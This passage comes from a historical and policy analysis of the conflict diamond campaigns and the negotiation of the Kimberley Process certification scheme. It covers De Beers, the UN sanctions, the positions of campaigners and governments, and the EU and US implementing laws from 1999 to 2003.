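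Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of year. UNITA's diamonds were worth perhaps US$700 million a year in 1996 and 1997, and Fatal Transactions put Sierra Leone's illegal exports at US$200 million a year. Together these make up about 13 percent of world output, which was worth roughly US$7 billion, though the RUF did not control all of the smuggling. By 1999, estimates for UNITA had fallen to between US$150 million and US$300 million, which would bring the total with Sierra Leone to 5 to 7 percent. The 15 percent estimate is therefore a little high even for the peak years, the 4 percent estimate is probably a little low for 1999, and Global Witness's 20 percent is hard to justify for any year.

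To reassure people, the industry publicised its estimate that only 4 percent of diamonds paid for wars. This did little good, because shoppers still could not tell whether their own diamonds were among them. The financial risk was also out of proportion to the value of the conflict diamonds. Four percent of the world's rough diamonds was worth about US$290 million, while shops sold about US$56 billion of diamond jewellery a year. A 1 percent fall in jewellery sales would have lost shops nearly twice what all the conflict diamonds were worth.

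The low figure also weakened the argument against controls. If so few stones came from rebels, the legitimate trade could easily do without them.

### Why the campaigners did not call a boycott

Diamonds earned Botswana about 79 percent of its export income and more than half of its government revenue. Namibia and South Africa also depended on them, though less heavily. All three were stable democracies with well-run mines, and a boycott would have hurt them badly. Nelson Mandela warned that a boycott could make the economies of Botswana and Namibia collapse. Nicky Oppenheimer, De Beers's chairman, argued that damage to the market would spread poverty without depleting the warlords' funds.

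Oppenheimer had an interest in saying so, but the campaigners mostly accepted the point about Botswana. Smillie and colleagues wrote that anyone considering a consumer campaign had to ask how many lives in Sierra Leone, Angola and the Congo the jobs elsewhere were worth. They said they wanted to improve the industry, and they avoided calling for a boycott. Yearsley was less apologetic, saying Oppenheimer's plan to automate plants in Botswana would put more people there out of work than Global Witness ever could.

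The campaigners probably also had a tactical reason for restraint. A boycott would have set them against Mandela and the southern African governments, whose help they needed. It would also have lost them support in Washington, where the State Department had promised to do nothing that endangered those countries' economies. Howard Jeter, one of the department's senior Africa officials, repeated the promise to Congress in May, according to the hearing record, *Africa's Diamonds* (House Committee on International Relations, 2000).

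The threat was still believable, partly because the groups in London and Ottawa could not have stopped a boycott if others had started one. Rory Anderson of World Vision, an American Christian charity, said campaigners had to persuade a network of 38,000 churches not to discourage engaged couples from buying diamond rings. In July 2000, Fowler warned the industry that it could face a boycott like the one against fur. Jackson thought the industry "was petrified and just could not afford to take the risk".

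### How De Beers changed its policy

In October 1999, as Fatal Transactions was holding its first press events, De Beers announced its withdrawal from Angola. Its offices worldwide would stop buying Angolan stones, and it would end its part in buying operations inside Angola. It was also reviewing its buying in Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The withdrawal went further than the UN had asked. Gooch called the announcement "a small but needed step".

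Bone said the company acted because by then it had "indisputable evidence" that it could not fully rely on Angola's certificates. That was true, but Global Witness had pointed out their faults ten months earlier, so the certificates alone do not explain the timing. Fowler's talks with the company and the consumer campaign probably both contributed to the decision.

At the end of February 2000, De Beers went further and said that, from its sale on 27 March, its invoices would guarantee that none of its diamonds came from areas of Africa controlled by rebels fighting a recognised government. It could promise this because it now got its stones from its own mines and from known suppliers such as Russia and Canada. Dealers who bought from many sellers on the open market could not easily make the same promise. Gooch said that the rest of the industry "must now follow".

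Other critics were less impressed. The Mail & Guardian's *De Beers* (2000) called the guarantee "laudable, if late", and accused the company of pretending not to know how UNITA's stones had reached its vaults before the sanctions. The guarantee also depended on De Beers's word. State Department officials had raised the idea of an independent audit of its stocks, which included stones from the years when it was buying heavily in Angola. When an American television programme challenged the company about those stocks a year later, a spokesman told JCK that the vast majority of the diamonds came from legitimate sources, implying that a few might not have.

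Global Policy Forum reported in May 2000 that De Beers also planned to make its sightholders promise in their contracts that they did not deal in conflict diamonds. A sightholder who broke the promise would risk losing access to the world's largest supplier, which would have worried many dealers more than a fine.

De Beers had commercial reasons for all this. Competition had increased, and the company was giving up its old policy of buying surplus stones. It no longer needed to try to buy every Angolan stone and could instead market its own as clean. Christine Gordon, an independent analyst, told Cowell that De Beers "stands to lose nothing by this financially". UNITA also had far fewer diamonds to sell by then, so De Beers could give in to the campaign at unusually low cost.

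### The first bills in Congress

Americans bought about half of the world's diamond jewellery, so the industry paid attention when Tony Hall, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, introduced a bill in late 1999. His CARAT Act would have required sellers to state clearly the country where each diamond was mined. Most trade groups thought this impractical, with some reason, since polished stones were hard to trace and American customs recorded their origin as the country where they were cut.

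Hall said the bill was not "written in stone". Yearsley thought Hall mainly wanted to start a debate and get the industry's attention. At the hearing in May 2000, Hall warned that if Congress, the government and the industry did not come up with concrete proposals, human rights groups would take up the cause and legitimate businesses would suffer.

The Clinton administration supported none of the early bills. *Trade in African Diamonds* (2000), the House Committee on Ways and Means' announcement of a second hearing that September, reports that the administration considered them unworkable and potentially harmful to the legal trade. Later that year, Hall was still urging the House to pass the CARAT Act, which had a new bill number. The United States did not pass its main law on conflict diamonds until April 2003, but the early bills gave the industry a reason to propose its own rules, since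 Congress might otherwise choose rules the industry could not follow.

### The Antwerp congress and the World Diamond Council

The World Diamond Congress is a meeting of the two main trade bodies, the World Federation of Diamond Bourses and the International Diamond Manufacturers Association. Outsiders do not usually attend, but government ministers, UN ambassadors, journalists and human rights groups all came when it met in Antwerp from 17 to 19 July 2000. The Security Council had banned uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone two weeks earlier, and governments had met at Kimberley in May to begin discussing certificates for all rough diamonds.

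On the last day, the two trade bodies adopted a joint resolution. They proposed that exporting countries seal and register every parcel of rough diamonds, and that importing countries pass laws to keep out unsealed parcels. Importers would also refuse all rough diamonds from countries that had not passed such laws. The trade bodies wanted criminal penalties for dealing in illicit stones and a code of conduct for their members.

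Less than two years earlier, De Beers had told Global Witness that buyers had to take a seller's word for where diamonds came from. Ian Smillie of Partnership Africa Canada said that campaigners were "startled" that the industry had "moved so far so quickly". Most of the plan depended on governments passing and enforcing laws, so the industry was offering to accept regulation more than to police itself, although it would still do the monitoring. In Amnesty International's *Joint press statement by civil society organisations following the World Diamond Congress* (2000), the campaigners welcomed the proposals but wanted independent monitoring and a role for experienced groups in the detailed work.

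The two trade bodies also created the World Diamond Council to represent the whole industry on conflict diamonds. They chartered it in Antwerp in July 2000, according to Runci (2000), *Statement of Matthew A. Runci, Ph.D*. Some accounts date it to 2001, but Runci gave this testimony to Congress on the council's behalf on 13 September 2000. By then it had received almost US$1 million from De Beers and other producers, according to Global Policy Forum (2000). According to the World Diamond Council's *The 20-Year Journey of the Architect of the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, the founders had meant to call it the International Diamond Council until someone remembered that another organisation already had that name.

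The good feeling faded as American campaigners came to think that the industry was taking too long to carry out its plan, and disagreed with it about what Congress should pass. According to JCK's *Conflict Diamond Issue*, Hall, Amnesty International USA, World Vision and others then announced a new consumer campaign, with leaflets and demonstrations outside shops such as Tiffany. They still did not call for a boycott.

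## Negotiating the certification scheme, 2000 to 2002

Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, called the first meeting of what became the Kimberley Process. Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups met on 11 and 12 May 2000 in Kimberley, the mining town that gave the talks their name. The governments included Botswana, Namibia, Britain and Canada, which was building up its own diamond industry. Belgium sent its foreign minister, Louis Michel. Campaigners who had been criticising Antwerp for well over a year also attended.

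According to Smillie, the meeting took its cue from Angola's certificates of origin, which smugglers had evaded by going through other countries. The delegates sketched a remedy in which every country that mined, traded or polished diamonds would join a system of certificates and back it with controls inside its own borders. Global Witness and Fowler had each suggested certificates for all producers before, but the World Diamond Council describes Kimberley as the first place where governments discussed an international system. The delegates assumed they could work one out in a few months. They took thirty. (Smillie counts 40, which is too many for talks that ran from May 2000 to November 2002.)

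### Did the Fowler Report bring about the meeting?

The producing countries were probably already working on diamond controls when the Panel of Experts recommended a conference on the subject in March 2000, so the meeting of governments in Kimberley two months later may not have been a response to the Panel. Wright (2012), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, dates the first joint effort to 1999 and writes that Botswana, Namibia and South Africa led it together with Belgium, Britain and the United States. Wright headed the British delegation only from October 2000, so he did not see this himself.

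Namibia's mining minister gave another early date. In February 2001 he told delegates that the countries concerned had discussed conflict diamonds "almost a year ago" at a mining investment conference in Cape Town, according to an article on Global Policy Forum's website. That would put the discussion within weeks of the Fowler Report, and perhaps before it.

The Security Council's April 2000 resolution mentioned the Panel's proposed meeting of experts separately from South Africa's Kimberley conference, which also suggests that the conference did not simply come from the Panel's proposal. Canada offered to sponsor the experts' meeting, and it probably would not have done so if everyone had regarded the two meetings as the same. A later UN General Assembly document welcomes "the African initiative that led to the Kimberley process" and does not credit the Panel in that passage.

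South Africa had its own reason to act because its government, Grant writes, feared what a consumer boycott would do to the economy. The Fowler Report made that fear more pressing by publicly embarrassing the diamond trade, but it probably did not cause the meeting. Fowler's visits to all three southern African producers in 1999 may have mattered more.

### From laboratory tests to a paper trail

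When Fowler visited Antwerp in June 1999, he hoped science could identify Angolan diamonds. The Diamond High Council (HRD) gave the job to Mark Van Bockstael, a geologist who ran its gemology institute. He brought in experts from two Belgian universities and looked at technology from the Canadian police. After about three months they gave up on a quick solution. They could find markers for some Angolan stones, but rivers had washed diamonds from northern Angola into the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and the alluvial stones on the two sides of the border were almost identical.

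In September 1999 Van Bockstael went to Luanda to help design a certificate that was hard to forge, and Angola introduced it that December. When a certified parcel reached Antwerp, Belgian customs sent a confirmation back to Luanda so that the two governments could compare what had left with what had arrived. Copying a certificate was no longer enough, because Luanda would receive a confirmation for an export that Angola had never recorded.

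Scientists were no closer to a physical test in January 2001, when the White House held a conference on the subject. *Other Facets* (2001), Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter on conflict diamonds, reported that participants generally agreed nobody had a foolproof and cheap way to identify or tag rough diamonds. One suggestion was to mark only the larger, more valuable stones, which smugglers preferred. Smillie later pointed out that any mark can be removed from a rough diamond, and that an unmarked stone proves nothing unless every legitimate producer in the world marks its stones.

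The scheme would depend on governments to issue certificates honestly, which is why the later disputes over inspection were so bitter.

### How the problem outgrew Angola

By the time of the Kimberley meeting, the RUF in Sierra Leone had become at least as notorious as UNITA, though it earned much less from diamonds. Grant cites a UN estimate that the RUF earned US$125 million a year at its peak. Rebel groups in the DRC were selling diamonds too.

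On 5 July 2000 the Security Council adopted resolution 1306, which banned the direct or indirect import of all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone for at least 18 months. The Council told the government to get a certificate of origin scheme working "as a matter of urgency", and wanted to see the scheme before it let certified stones leave the country again. In Angola, it had exempted certified stones from the first day of the sanctions, before anyone had checked whether the certificates were reliable.

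The government had a strong incentive to hurry because it could not legally export rough diamonds in the meantime. HRD staff helped present the new certificate in Freetown on 12 October. The government resumed exports that day with the Council's approval, according to *Diamonds are the heart of matter*. The interruption had lasted little more than three months.

Sierra Leone's scheme served as a trial for the worldwide one. When negotiators met in Brussels in April 2001 to discuss a common certificate, they had in mind something very close to Sierra Leone's. But when several Sierra Leonean civil society groups met in Bo that January, some participants argued that rebel diamonds were entering official exports despite the scheme, and pointed to the many buyers who had set up in Bo and nearby Kenema. The RUF still held the main diamond fields, and a buyer who obtained its stones could try to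 export them with genuine papers. One campaigner thought the only solution was to drive the rebels from the mines by force.

Sierra Leone's certificate also did not stop stones from leaving through Liberia, whose president, Charles Taylor, supported the RUF. Liberia had been the main outlet long before the certificate existed, but the certificate gave smugglers one more reason to use it. A UN panel accused Liberia of diamond smuggling in December 2000, and on 7 March 2001 the Council adopted resolution 1343, which gave Taylor two months to stop helping the RUF. Liberia announced that it had grounded its aircraft and suspended its own diamond exports while it prepared a certificate. The Council was not satisfied, and from 7 May it banned all rough diamonds from Liberia for an initial 12 months.

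The Council also urged every diamond exporter in West Africa to adopt a certificate like Sierra Leone's. Diamonds could otherwise leave through a neighbouring country, as they did from the DRC. The DRC had recently given one company, International Diamond Industries, a monopoly on its diamond exports, but most Congolese dealers ignored it and crossed the river to Brazzaville, in the Republic of the Congo, which according to a UN panel produced no diamonds. The June 2001 issue of *Other Facets* reported that an estimated US$60 million of Congolese stones reached the world market that way in three months. The DRC was trying to raise money for its war rather than to stop rebels, but its dealers evaded the rule just as UNITA's couriers had evaded Angola's. The DRC then cancelled the monopoly and asked the HRD about a certificate.

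By mid-2001 customs officers had to apply three separate diamond bans, each with different terms. None covered Congo-Brazzaville or Gambia, which had no diamonds but appeared in Belgian customs records as a source of them. Adding countries one at a time would not have kept up with smugglers, who could change routes much faster than the Security Council could adopt resolutions.

### Keeping the talks out of the UN

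The industry produced the first detailed draft, a paper on import and export controls that the World Diamond Council released in September 2000. Van Bockstael was its main author. Runci told the US Congress that month that each government would supervise a dedicated import and export office to handle the sealed parcels the industry had proposed in July. Under the plan, banks, insurers and shipping companies would have to drop any customer who knowingly dealt in conflict diamonds.

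Delegates discussed the draft at three meetings that autumn. The first, in Windhoek, began without Sierra Leone or the DRC, as the Mail & Guardian's *War mongers snub blood diamond indaba* (2000) reported. In Pretoria on 21 September, ministers from 20 countries agreed on the principle of an international certification scheme. Britain then invited a wider group to London on 25 and 26 October, hoping to interest important states that had stayed away. Representatives of 36 governments came, according to the conference's press release, *London Conference Tackles Global Diamond Certification* (2000), and agreed to take a resolution to the UN General Assembly.

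Wright says that governments, companies and campaigners all rejected UN-run negotiations "with equal enthusiasm". They expected UN diplomats to spend their time arguing and bargaining, and believed that people who knew the diamond trade would achieve more, and sooner. Many delegations kept the same core members for three years, and Wright recalls that they came to trust one another enough to fix problems by phone from their capitals.

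Around 20 countries had agreed on a principle in Pretoria, but they still needed the UN's help to widen participation, because a scheme without Russia, India or China would have had major gaps. On 1 December 2000, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 55/56, which gave an "expanded" Kimberley Process the job of drafting a detailed proposal. The General Assembly cannot compel states to join, but its backing made it harder for a government to dismiss the talks as a private project of South Africa, Britain and the diamond trade.

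The resolution was a compromise, because its drafters had to satisfy every government. They asked for a "simple and workable" scheme based on national certification schemes and internationally agreed minimum standards. Smillie calls this cleverly worded. A government that disliked outside inspection could now say that the General Assembly had asked for a simple, national scheme.

Wright's argument about speed is only partly convincing. Most governments had to consult their departments of trade, customs, mining, justice and foreign affairs before agreeing to anything, and would have had to in any forum. The talks also slowed as they grew, since someone had to explain the subject to each new delegation. But it is hard to imagine a formal UN conference letting a diamond company's staff and two small campaign groups help write the text.

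### Deciding by consensus

The participants decided early on to act only by consensus, which meant that one determined government could block a proposal. Wright presents this as a strength because it guaranteed everyone a hearing. There was probably also a practical reason, since a certification scheme works only if nearly all the major mining, trading and polishing countries apply it. If the others had outvoted Russia, then the second-largest producer, they would have had no way to make it check parcels of diamonds in Moscow.

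Deciding by consensus favoured the governments that wanted the weakest rules. Smillie writes that the United States, Russia and China were all hostile at first, worried about the cost, the workload and the regulation of trade. India, with a million cutters and polishers, and Israel, one of the largest trading centres after Antwerp, joined late. Any of these governments could hold out for a weaker rule, while one that wanted a stronger rule could only threaten to leave.

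### How campaigners and De Beers took part

Wright says that governments, industry and campaigners negotiated "on an equal footing", an unusual arrangement that some governments disliked. The more authoritarian ones saw campaigners as intruders with no popular mandate. They also did not want competitors looking into their state-run diamond businesses.

Governments and the other participants did not take part on quite equal terms. At Windhoek in February 2001, governments met alone before the others joined them for a three-day technical workshop. The June 2001 *Other Facets* observed that the talks were becoming more governmental as the size of the problem became clearer.

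Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada represented the campaigners. Wright names only these two, though Oxfam International also attended in Windhoek, and six groups were present in Brussels. They had the backing of a coalition that Smillie puts at more than 200 organisations, including Amnesty International and World Vision. Its members met on the sidelines to agree on positions. Some people outside the talks accused the negotiators of selling out whenever they compromised. Mining unions from southern Africa took part at first but could not afford to continue, so miners had little say in the later rounds.

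Campaigners also kept up pressure from outside the talks. On 14 February 2001, the first day of the Windhoek workshop, Amnesty International launched a Valentine's Day campaign in the United States with 73 other organisations. Amnesty had described the campaign as a warning, and some industry delegates called it a "direct shot" at them.

Elected officers of the World Diamond Council spoke for the industry. Wright, who watched them for years, calls the council a "fig leaf" and says that De Beers made the decisions. De Beers staff sat quietly in the second row and settled matters during the breaks. He thinks this helped, because De Beers wanted a scheme and pressured other companies to accept one. It also meant that thousands of small dealers, who would have to follow the new rules, had to accept the decisions of a company that had already stopped buying on the open market.

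### A missed deadline

In Windhoek, delegates complained that there was no plan. Canada proposed one that set a subject for each of four more meetings and aimed for a finished proposal by December 2001.

The first of the four meetings took place in Brussels on 25 and 26 April, with 38 governments present. They went through the results of a questionnaire about national controls and argued over free trade zones, and over whether anyone could track a mixed parcel after it had reached its first trading centre. They agreed only to meet again. Several delegations said they had come without authority to agree to anything. The campaigners said in a press release that they were "profoundly disappointed", which annoyed some officials, although many of them privately agreed.

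The July meeting in Moscow went better, and JCK reported that representatives of 34 countries approved the basics of a tracking system. The next meeting opened in London on 11 September 2001. It stalled over industry self-regulation and credible international monitoring, according to Gberie (2001) in *Conflict Diamonds And the Global Fight*. The British charity ActionAid had organised a petition that month because it feared governments were losing interest.

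The attacks in the United States on 11 September 2001 gave the campaigners a new argument. Before the ministerial meeting in Botswana that November, they accused the governments blocking a strong scheme of ignoring tens of thousands of Africans killed by terror. Global Witness' *NGOs fear conflict diamond process may fail* (2001) said that anything less than an effective plan would mock "the current international resolve on terrorism".

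In Botswana, the delegates technically finished the minimum standards close to Canada's deadline, but so much remained open that they had to arrange an extra meeting in Ottawa in March 2002, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *NGO Report* (2002). More than 70 organisations signed a petition on four outstanding issues, and local groups performed street theatre outside the meeting. The General Assembly had reiterated its firm support five days earlier. According to the official communiqué (Kimberley Process, 2002), 37 countries and the European Community took part.

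### Independent inspection

The longest dispute was about who would check that governments kept their promises. In July 2000, according to the United Nations summary of his press conference, Fowler said the industry had proposed that a council of companies, governments and international organisations monitor compliance with a system that would be "fully verified and audited". Campaigners spent the next two years trying to hold the parties to a similar standard.

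The campaigners wanted regular, independent reviews of every participant. Some governments agreed, but others saw reviews as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and under the consensus rule their refusal was enough to block the proposal. When the campaigners raised the subject again after the scheme had started, Israel and Australia were among the strongest opponents.

The compromise allowed a review only where there were "significant indications of non-compliance", a phrase nobody defined, and only if the country under suspicion agreed. A government whose officials were selling certificates to smugglers could refuse the review. Two months before the final meeting, Smillie warned in *The Kimberley Process* that without proper monitoring the scheme would create "a false sense of security" and put the entire industry at risk. His concern for the industry was reasonable, because a shopper who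 learned that a trusted certificate was worthless might be angrier than one who had never heard of certificates.

### Access to company books

Even an honest government would know little about what happened to diamonds after import unless someone checked the dealers' accounts. Traders had always worked with little regulation. Many were small family firms that dealt in cash without formal contracts, and the prospect of officials reading their records alarmed them. Israel feared that campaigners would soon examine individual dealers' accounts and bring the trade to a halt.

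Smillie insists that the campaigners only ever wanted what he calls a "systems audit", in which reviewers would test whether a government's controls worked and leave it to that government to check individual companies. Wright remembers that some groups outside the negotiations saw the compromise on inspecting and auditing the industry's books as a sell-out, so the coalition was probably less united than Smillie suggests.

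The industry largely got what it wanted. Each government remained responsible for its own dealers, and in trading and polishing countries the scheme relied on a chain of warranties, in which each seller promises the next buyer that the stones are not conflict diamonds. That left the scheme weakest inside the trading centres, where the Panel had found dealers reselling UNITA's stones, because a dealer willing to buy smuggled diamonds would presumably also sign a false warranty.

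### Statistics

The campaigners did better on statistics. They insisted that every country publish what it mined, exported and imported, so that anyone could compare one country's exports with another's imports. Partnership Africa Canada knew such comparisons were useful because one had exposed the "Liberian" diamonds in Antwerp. The negotiators agreed that countries would report trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year.

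This was a large concession for Russia, which treated its diamond data as a state secret. It accepted the rule but did not follow it for a long time. Global Witness' *Major Diamond Player in Non-Compliance with Worldwide Agreement* criticized Russia for failing to report for almost two years. Its parliament had passed a law to declassify the figures months earlier, but President Putin had not signed it. Russia was due to take over as chair of the Kimberley Process within months. The other participants had thus brought a major producer into the scheme, but without some of the figures they needed to check it.

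### No permanent secretariat

In January 2000, Smillie and his colleagues had asked for a permanent commission under the UN. Several governments also wanted a strong organisation, but others worried about cost, and the final scheme had no secretariat, staff or budget. It would have an annual meeting and a chair that rotated among governments.

South Africa did the work of a secretariat from May 2000 and remained chair until the end of 2003, according to the December 2003 issue of *Other Facets*. This arrangement saved everyone else money and avoided an argument over where to put an office, but it also made the scheme depend on whichever government held the chair. After a year of operation, participants were still not submitting regular and accurate statistics, and nobody had the full-time job of chasing them.

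The negotiators let each country design and print its own certificate, so a customs officer might need to recognise as many as 50 different documents. Belgium had struggled to verify certificates from just one country, Angola.

### Taiwan and the question of who could join

China and the campaigners both wanted a committee to examine the credentials of applicants. The campaigners wanted to keep out governments that had helped smugglers, while China, according to Smillie, wanted to keep out Taiwan, though it never said so. The United States wanted to admit any government that applied.

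Taiwan traded diamonds with Shanghai, among other places, so leaving it out would have opened a gap in the scheme. Wright says it took "a great deal of political effort" to persuade China to sit at the same table as Taiwan, especially as China was already unhappy about Hong Kong's partly independent role. Taiwan eventually obtained a workable place without full recognition. Grant reports that, as Chinese Taipei, it meets the minimum requirements and the Kimberley Process recognises it as an importer and exporter.

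The negotiators opened the scheme to any government "willing and able" to meet its requirements, but appointed nobody to judge whether a government was able. Dropping the credentials committee avoided a dispute over Taiwan, but it also meant that a government the UN had accused of trafficking could join.

### A declaration instead of a treaty

Campaigners wanted a legally binding agreement, but most governments wanted a voluntary one that relied as far as possible on their existing laws. Dozens of countries would also have had to ratify a treaty, which could have taken years, and smugglers could have used any country that was slow to ratify.

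The governments chose a political declaration, so a state that broke its commitments would not be violating a treaty. Smillie writes that no government signed anything, although Wright describes the scheme as "signed in 2003". The rules would bind a participant's dealers only once it had written them into national law, which nearly all participants then had to do.

Late in the talks, governments also disagreed about whether to ask the World Trade Organization (WTO) for approval, since refusing to buy diamonds from states outside the scheme might break its free trade rules. Canada and a few others wanted to ask. Switzerland thought it safer to go ahead and ask for forgiveness if anyone complained, because a WTO refusal would probably destroy the scheme. A serious challenge seemed unlikely because all five permanent members of the Security Council were taking part. The governments never settled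 the matter, and only Canada, the United States, Israel, Japan and seven others applied for a waiver.

### Interlaken, November 2002

The last meeting took place in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002. Delegates adopted the Interlaken Declaration, agreeing to launch the certification scheme on 1 January 2003.

The campaigners had to decide whether to accept the scheme. They had failed to get regular inspection, a binding treaty or any check on who could join. After two and a half years as participants, they and the industry would be "observers". Smillie thought that if they walked out, the process would probably collapse and end in a consumer war, which neither the campaigners nor the industry wanted. They decided to stay, which would at least let them try to strengthen the rules from inside.

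A government could join the scheme at Interlaken by having its representative raise a hand. Norway, which had no significant diamond business, joined out of concern about conflict diamonds. Burkina Faso also joined, less than three years after the Panel of Experts accused its president of protecting UNITA's diamond deals in Ouagadougou.

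## Closing the trade to non-members: the rules of 2003 and what they cover

Since 2003, customs officers in Kimberley Process countries have had to check that every parcel of rough diamonds comes from another participant, in a sealed container, with a valid certificate. They no longer need to suspect that the stones are Angolan before stopping a parcel.

### A parcel from Freetown to Antwerp

Suppose an exporter in Freetown has bought diamonds from diggers around Kenema and wants to sell them in Antwerp. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002) covers both the export from Sierra Leone and the import into Belgium, because it reprints the scheme in full and adds the EU's own rules.

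Sierra Leone's domestic controls come first. Under the scheme, each participant should have controls "designed to eliminate the presence of conflict diamonds" from its exports, but its government decides how they work. An annex recommends that governments license every dealer, exporter and small-scale digger, and make dealers keep records of their purchases for five years. Governments only have to take these recommendations into account "where appropriate". Officials who handle the diamonds later can do little about bad controls at this stage, because the certificate only records what officials in Freetown believed about the stones.

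The exporter takes the parcel to a government office, which seals the stones in a tamper-resistant container and issues the certificate. The certificate is numbered and forgery-resistant, and lists the exporter, the importer, the weight in carats, the value in dollars and an expiry date. It has to name the country of origin only if all the stones come from one country. The scheme also suggests that the office email these details to Antwerp, so that officials there know what to expect.

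In Antwerp, Belgian officials check the seals and the certificate. They can open every container, or select some based on risk, to compare the contents with the paperwork. If everything is in order, they have ten working days to confirm the import. If not, they detain the shipment and have a month to notify the authority that supposedly issued the certificate. The European Commission must give them authenticated samples of each participant's certificates, stamps and signatures. Belgium lacked this information when it tried to check Angola's certificates in 1998.

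The last step is to send a confirmation of receipt from Antwerp to Freetown, with the certificate number and the weight. Angola and Belgium had already used such confirmations to guard against forgery. Under the scheme's main text, all importers are to send them, but the annex only suggests doing so "where applicable and when requested".

According to Grant, customs officers must confiscate a parcel that arrives without a certificate, though they may send it back if the mistake looks honest. By 2006, half of the members had recorded at least one violation. The EU had recorded 26, more than any other member, and had seized stones worth about US$1.5 million since 2003. In 2006, US$35.7 billion of rough diamond exports carried certificates. The low value of the seizures is poor evidence that smuggling was rare, because a competent smuggler would get a genuine certificate before reaching customs.

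### What happens after the first import

The Antwerp dealer who buys the parcel may mix it with others and sell some of the stones to a polisher in India. To export them, he needs an EU certificate and must provide "conclusive evidence" that he imported the stones lawfully. If he belongs to a trade organisation that the European Commission has approved, officials may accept his signed declaration.

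Approved organisations must require their members to put a written guarantee on every invoice, keep the invoices for three years, and have an independent auditor check them. The organisations must also expel serious offenders. These rules were a real improvement on how Antwerp's trade worked in 2000, but an auditor who sees only invoices will not notice if a dealer swaps the stones.

Participants in the scheme mined 147 million carats of diamonds in 2003 and issued certificates for more than 450 million, according to a report from the scheme's chair that was sent to the UN General Assembly (Rock 2004, *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*). A stone needs a new certificate each time it leaves a participant's territory, so re-exports must have made up about two thirds of the certified carats, or more. The reliability of the certificates for these re-exports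 depended on trading centres' records.

The EU also needed rules for diamonds that were already in Europe when the new controls began. Governments could certify these stocks, and officials would then treat them as lawful imports. There was probably no better option, since nobody could have traced them all. But any UNITA diamonds still in Antwerp could now leave with official certificates.

The scheme covers diamonds that are only sawn, split or roughly shaped, but not polished ones, so a smuggler who has his diamonds polished before they cross a border doesn't need a certificate.

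### From a forbidden source to a closed club

The 1998 ban applied only to Angolan diamonds without an Angolan certificate. The European Commission said in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation implementing the Kimberley Process certification scheme* (2002) that the UN's diamond sanctions had failed to keep conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade.

Participants in the Kimberley scheme may trade rough diamonds with one another, under certificates, but must not import them from or export them to anyone else. This makes the scheme a trading club, a group of states that trade a good under common rules and refuse to trade it with outsiders.

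The difference matters most for UNITA's old route through Zambia. Zambia was not on the list of participants that the chair published in July 2003. Once the ban on trade with non-participants applied, a Belgian official had to refuse a Zambian parcel even if he believed the declaration. If Zambia had joined, it would have had to certify its exports and publish its production figures. Its production was close to zero, so large exports would have looked suspicious.

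The rule also affects countries that mine no diamonds. A polishing centre in a non-member country cannot buy rough diamonds from any participant, so its factories would have to depend on what other non-members could supply.

Excluding non-members hurts honest sellers, who lose their market if their government fails to join. The Security Council had avoided this kind of harm in 1998 by exempting certified stones from its sanctions. The Kimberley Process accepted it, assuming that most governments would rather pass a law than lose the trade.

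### When joining pays

A hypothetical example shows the incentive to join. Suppose a state exports rough diamonds that would sell for US$100 million within the Kimberley Process. Outside it, the few remaining buyers would pay 30 percent less because they know the state cannot sell elsewhere. The licences, inspections and certificates needed for membership would cost the state US$5 million a year.

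| Invented figures, US$ million a year | Few buyers outside | Many buyers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Sales inside the club | 100 | 100 |
| Discount outside the club | 30 percent | 3 percent |
| Sales outside the club | 70 | 97 |
| Cost of compliance | 5 | 5 |
| Net gain from joining | 25 | −2 |

If few buyers stay outside, joining raises sales by US$30 million and costs US$5 million, so the state gains US$25 million. If enough buyers stay outside to compete for its stones, the discount shrinks to 3 percent. Joining then raises sales by only US$3 million, and the state loses US$2 million. The state breaks even at a discount of 5 percent.

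The incentive to join therefore depends on who else has joined. A scheme that included only Botswana and Belgium would have put little pressure on other countries. By July 2003, the participants included the EU, the United States, India, Israel and Russia. The chair's report that Rock sent to the UN estimated that all the participants together mined more than 99.8 percent of the world's rough diamonds, and that the producers outside the scheme could mine at most 250,000 carats a year. Its evidence about prices outside the scheme was much weaker, consisting only of anecdotes from Africa that dealers were finding uncertified stones harder to sell.

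The example leaves out the more tempting choice of joining without complying. A state that does this gets the full US$100 million, saves most of the US$5 million, and can also earn money by certifying its neighbours' smuggled stones. The club can prevent this only if it is willing to expel members.

### How the rule became law

The chair's report calls the Kimberley Process "a political, not a legal, agreement", and the scheme mostly sets out what participants "should" do. A trader could go to prison for breaking the rules only if his own country had made them law.

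The EU adopted its regulation on 20 December 2002, but suspended the import and export controls until all participants could start together. It let member states set the penalties, provided offenders could not keep any profit. The regulation also applies to EU nationals and forbids them to take part knowingly in evading the rules. This probably narrows the gap that the 1998 ban left for dealers who bought UNITA's diamonds abroad.

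The U.S. *Clean Diamond Trade Act* became law on 25 April 2003. It requires the president to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond, "from whatever source", that has not gone through the Kimberley scheme. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to US$50,000. Unlike the earlier CARAT bill, the act does not require jewellers to state where each diamond came from, and leaves the checking to governments and importers.

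Congress also let the president waive the ban, although the scheme itself has no such exception. He may exempt a country for up to a year at a time if it is taking effective steps to implement the scheme, or if he decides that an exemption is in the national interest.

The act applies only while the United States has a waiver from the WTO or while a relevant Security Council decision under Chapter VII is in force. Congress was evidently less willing than Switzerland to act first and seek approval later. The WTO has had to keep extending its waiver, and the notes in the U.S. Code record one extension from 2019 through 2024.

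On 28 January 2003 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1459. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for ‘Kimberley Process’* (2003), the Council "strongly supports" the scheme and "urges" all states to take part. The Council could have settled the legal question by ordering all states to refuse uncertified diamonds, but it did not, and joining remained voluntary. A government that stayed out risked losing its customers but was not breaking international law.

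In resolution 1459, the Council also linked the scheme's origins to its own response to the Fowler Report. It recalled that resolution 1295, which was that response, had welcomed "the proposal that led to the adoption of the Interlaken Declaration", meaning the Panel's proposal for a conference of experts. The press release about resolution 1459 says instead that the process began with a decision by southern African countries. That account fits the dates better, and the Council had some reason to emphasise its own part.

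### Deciding who was in

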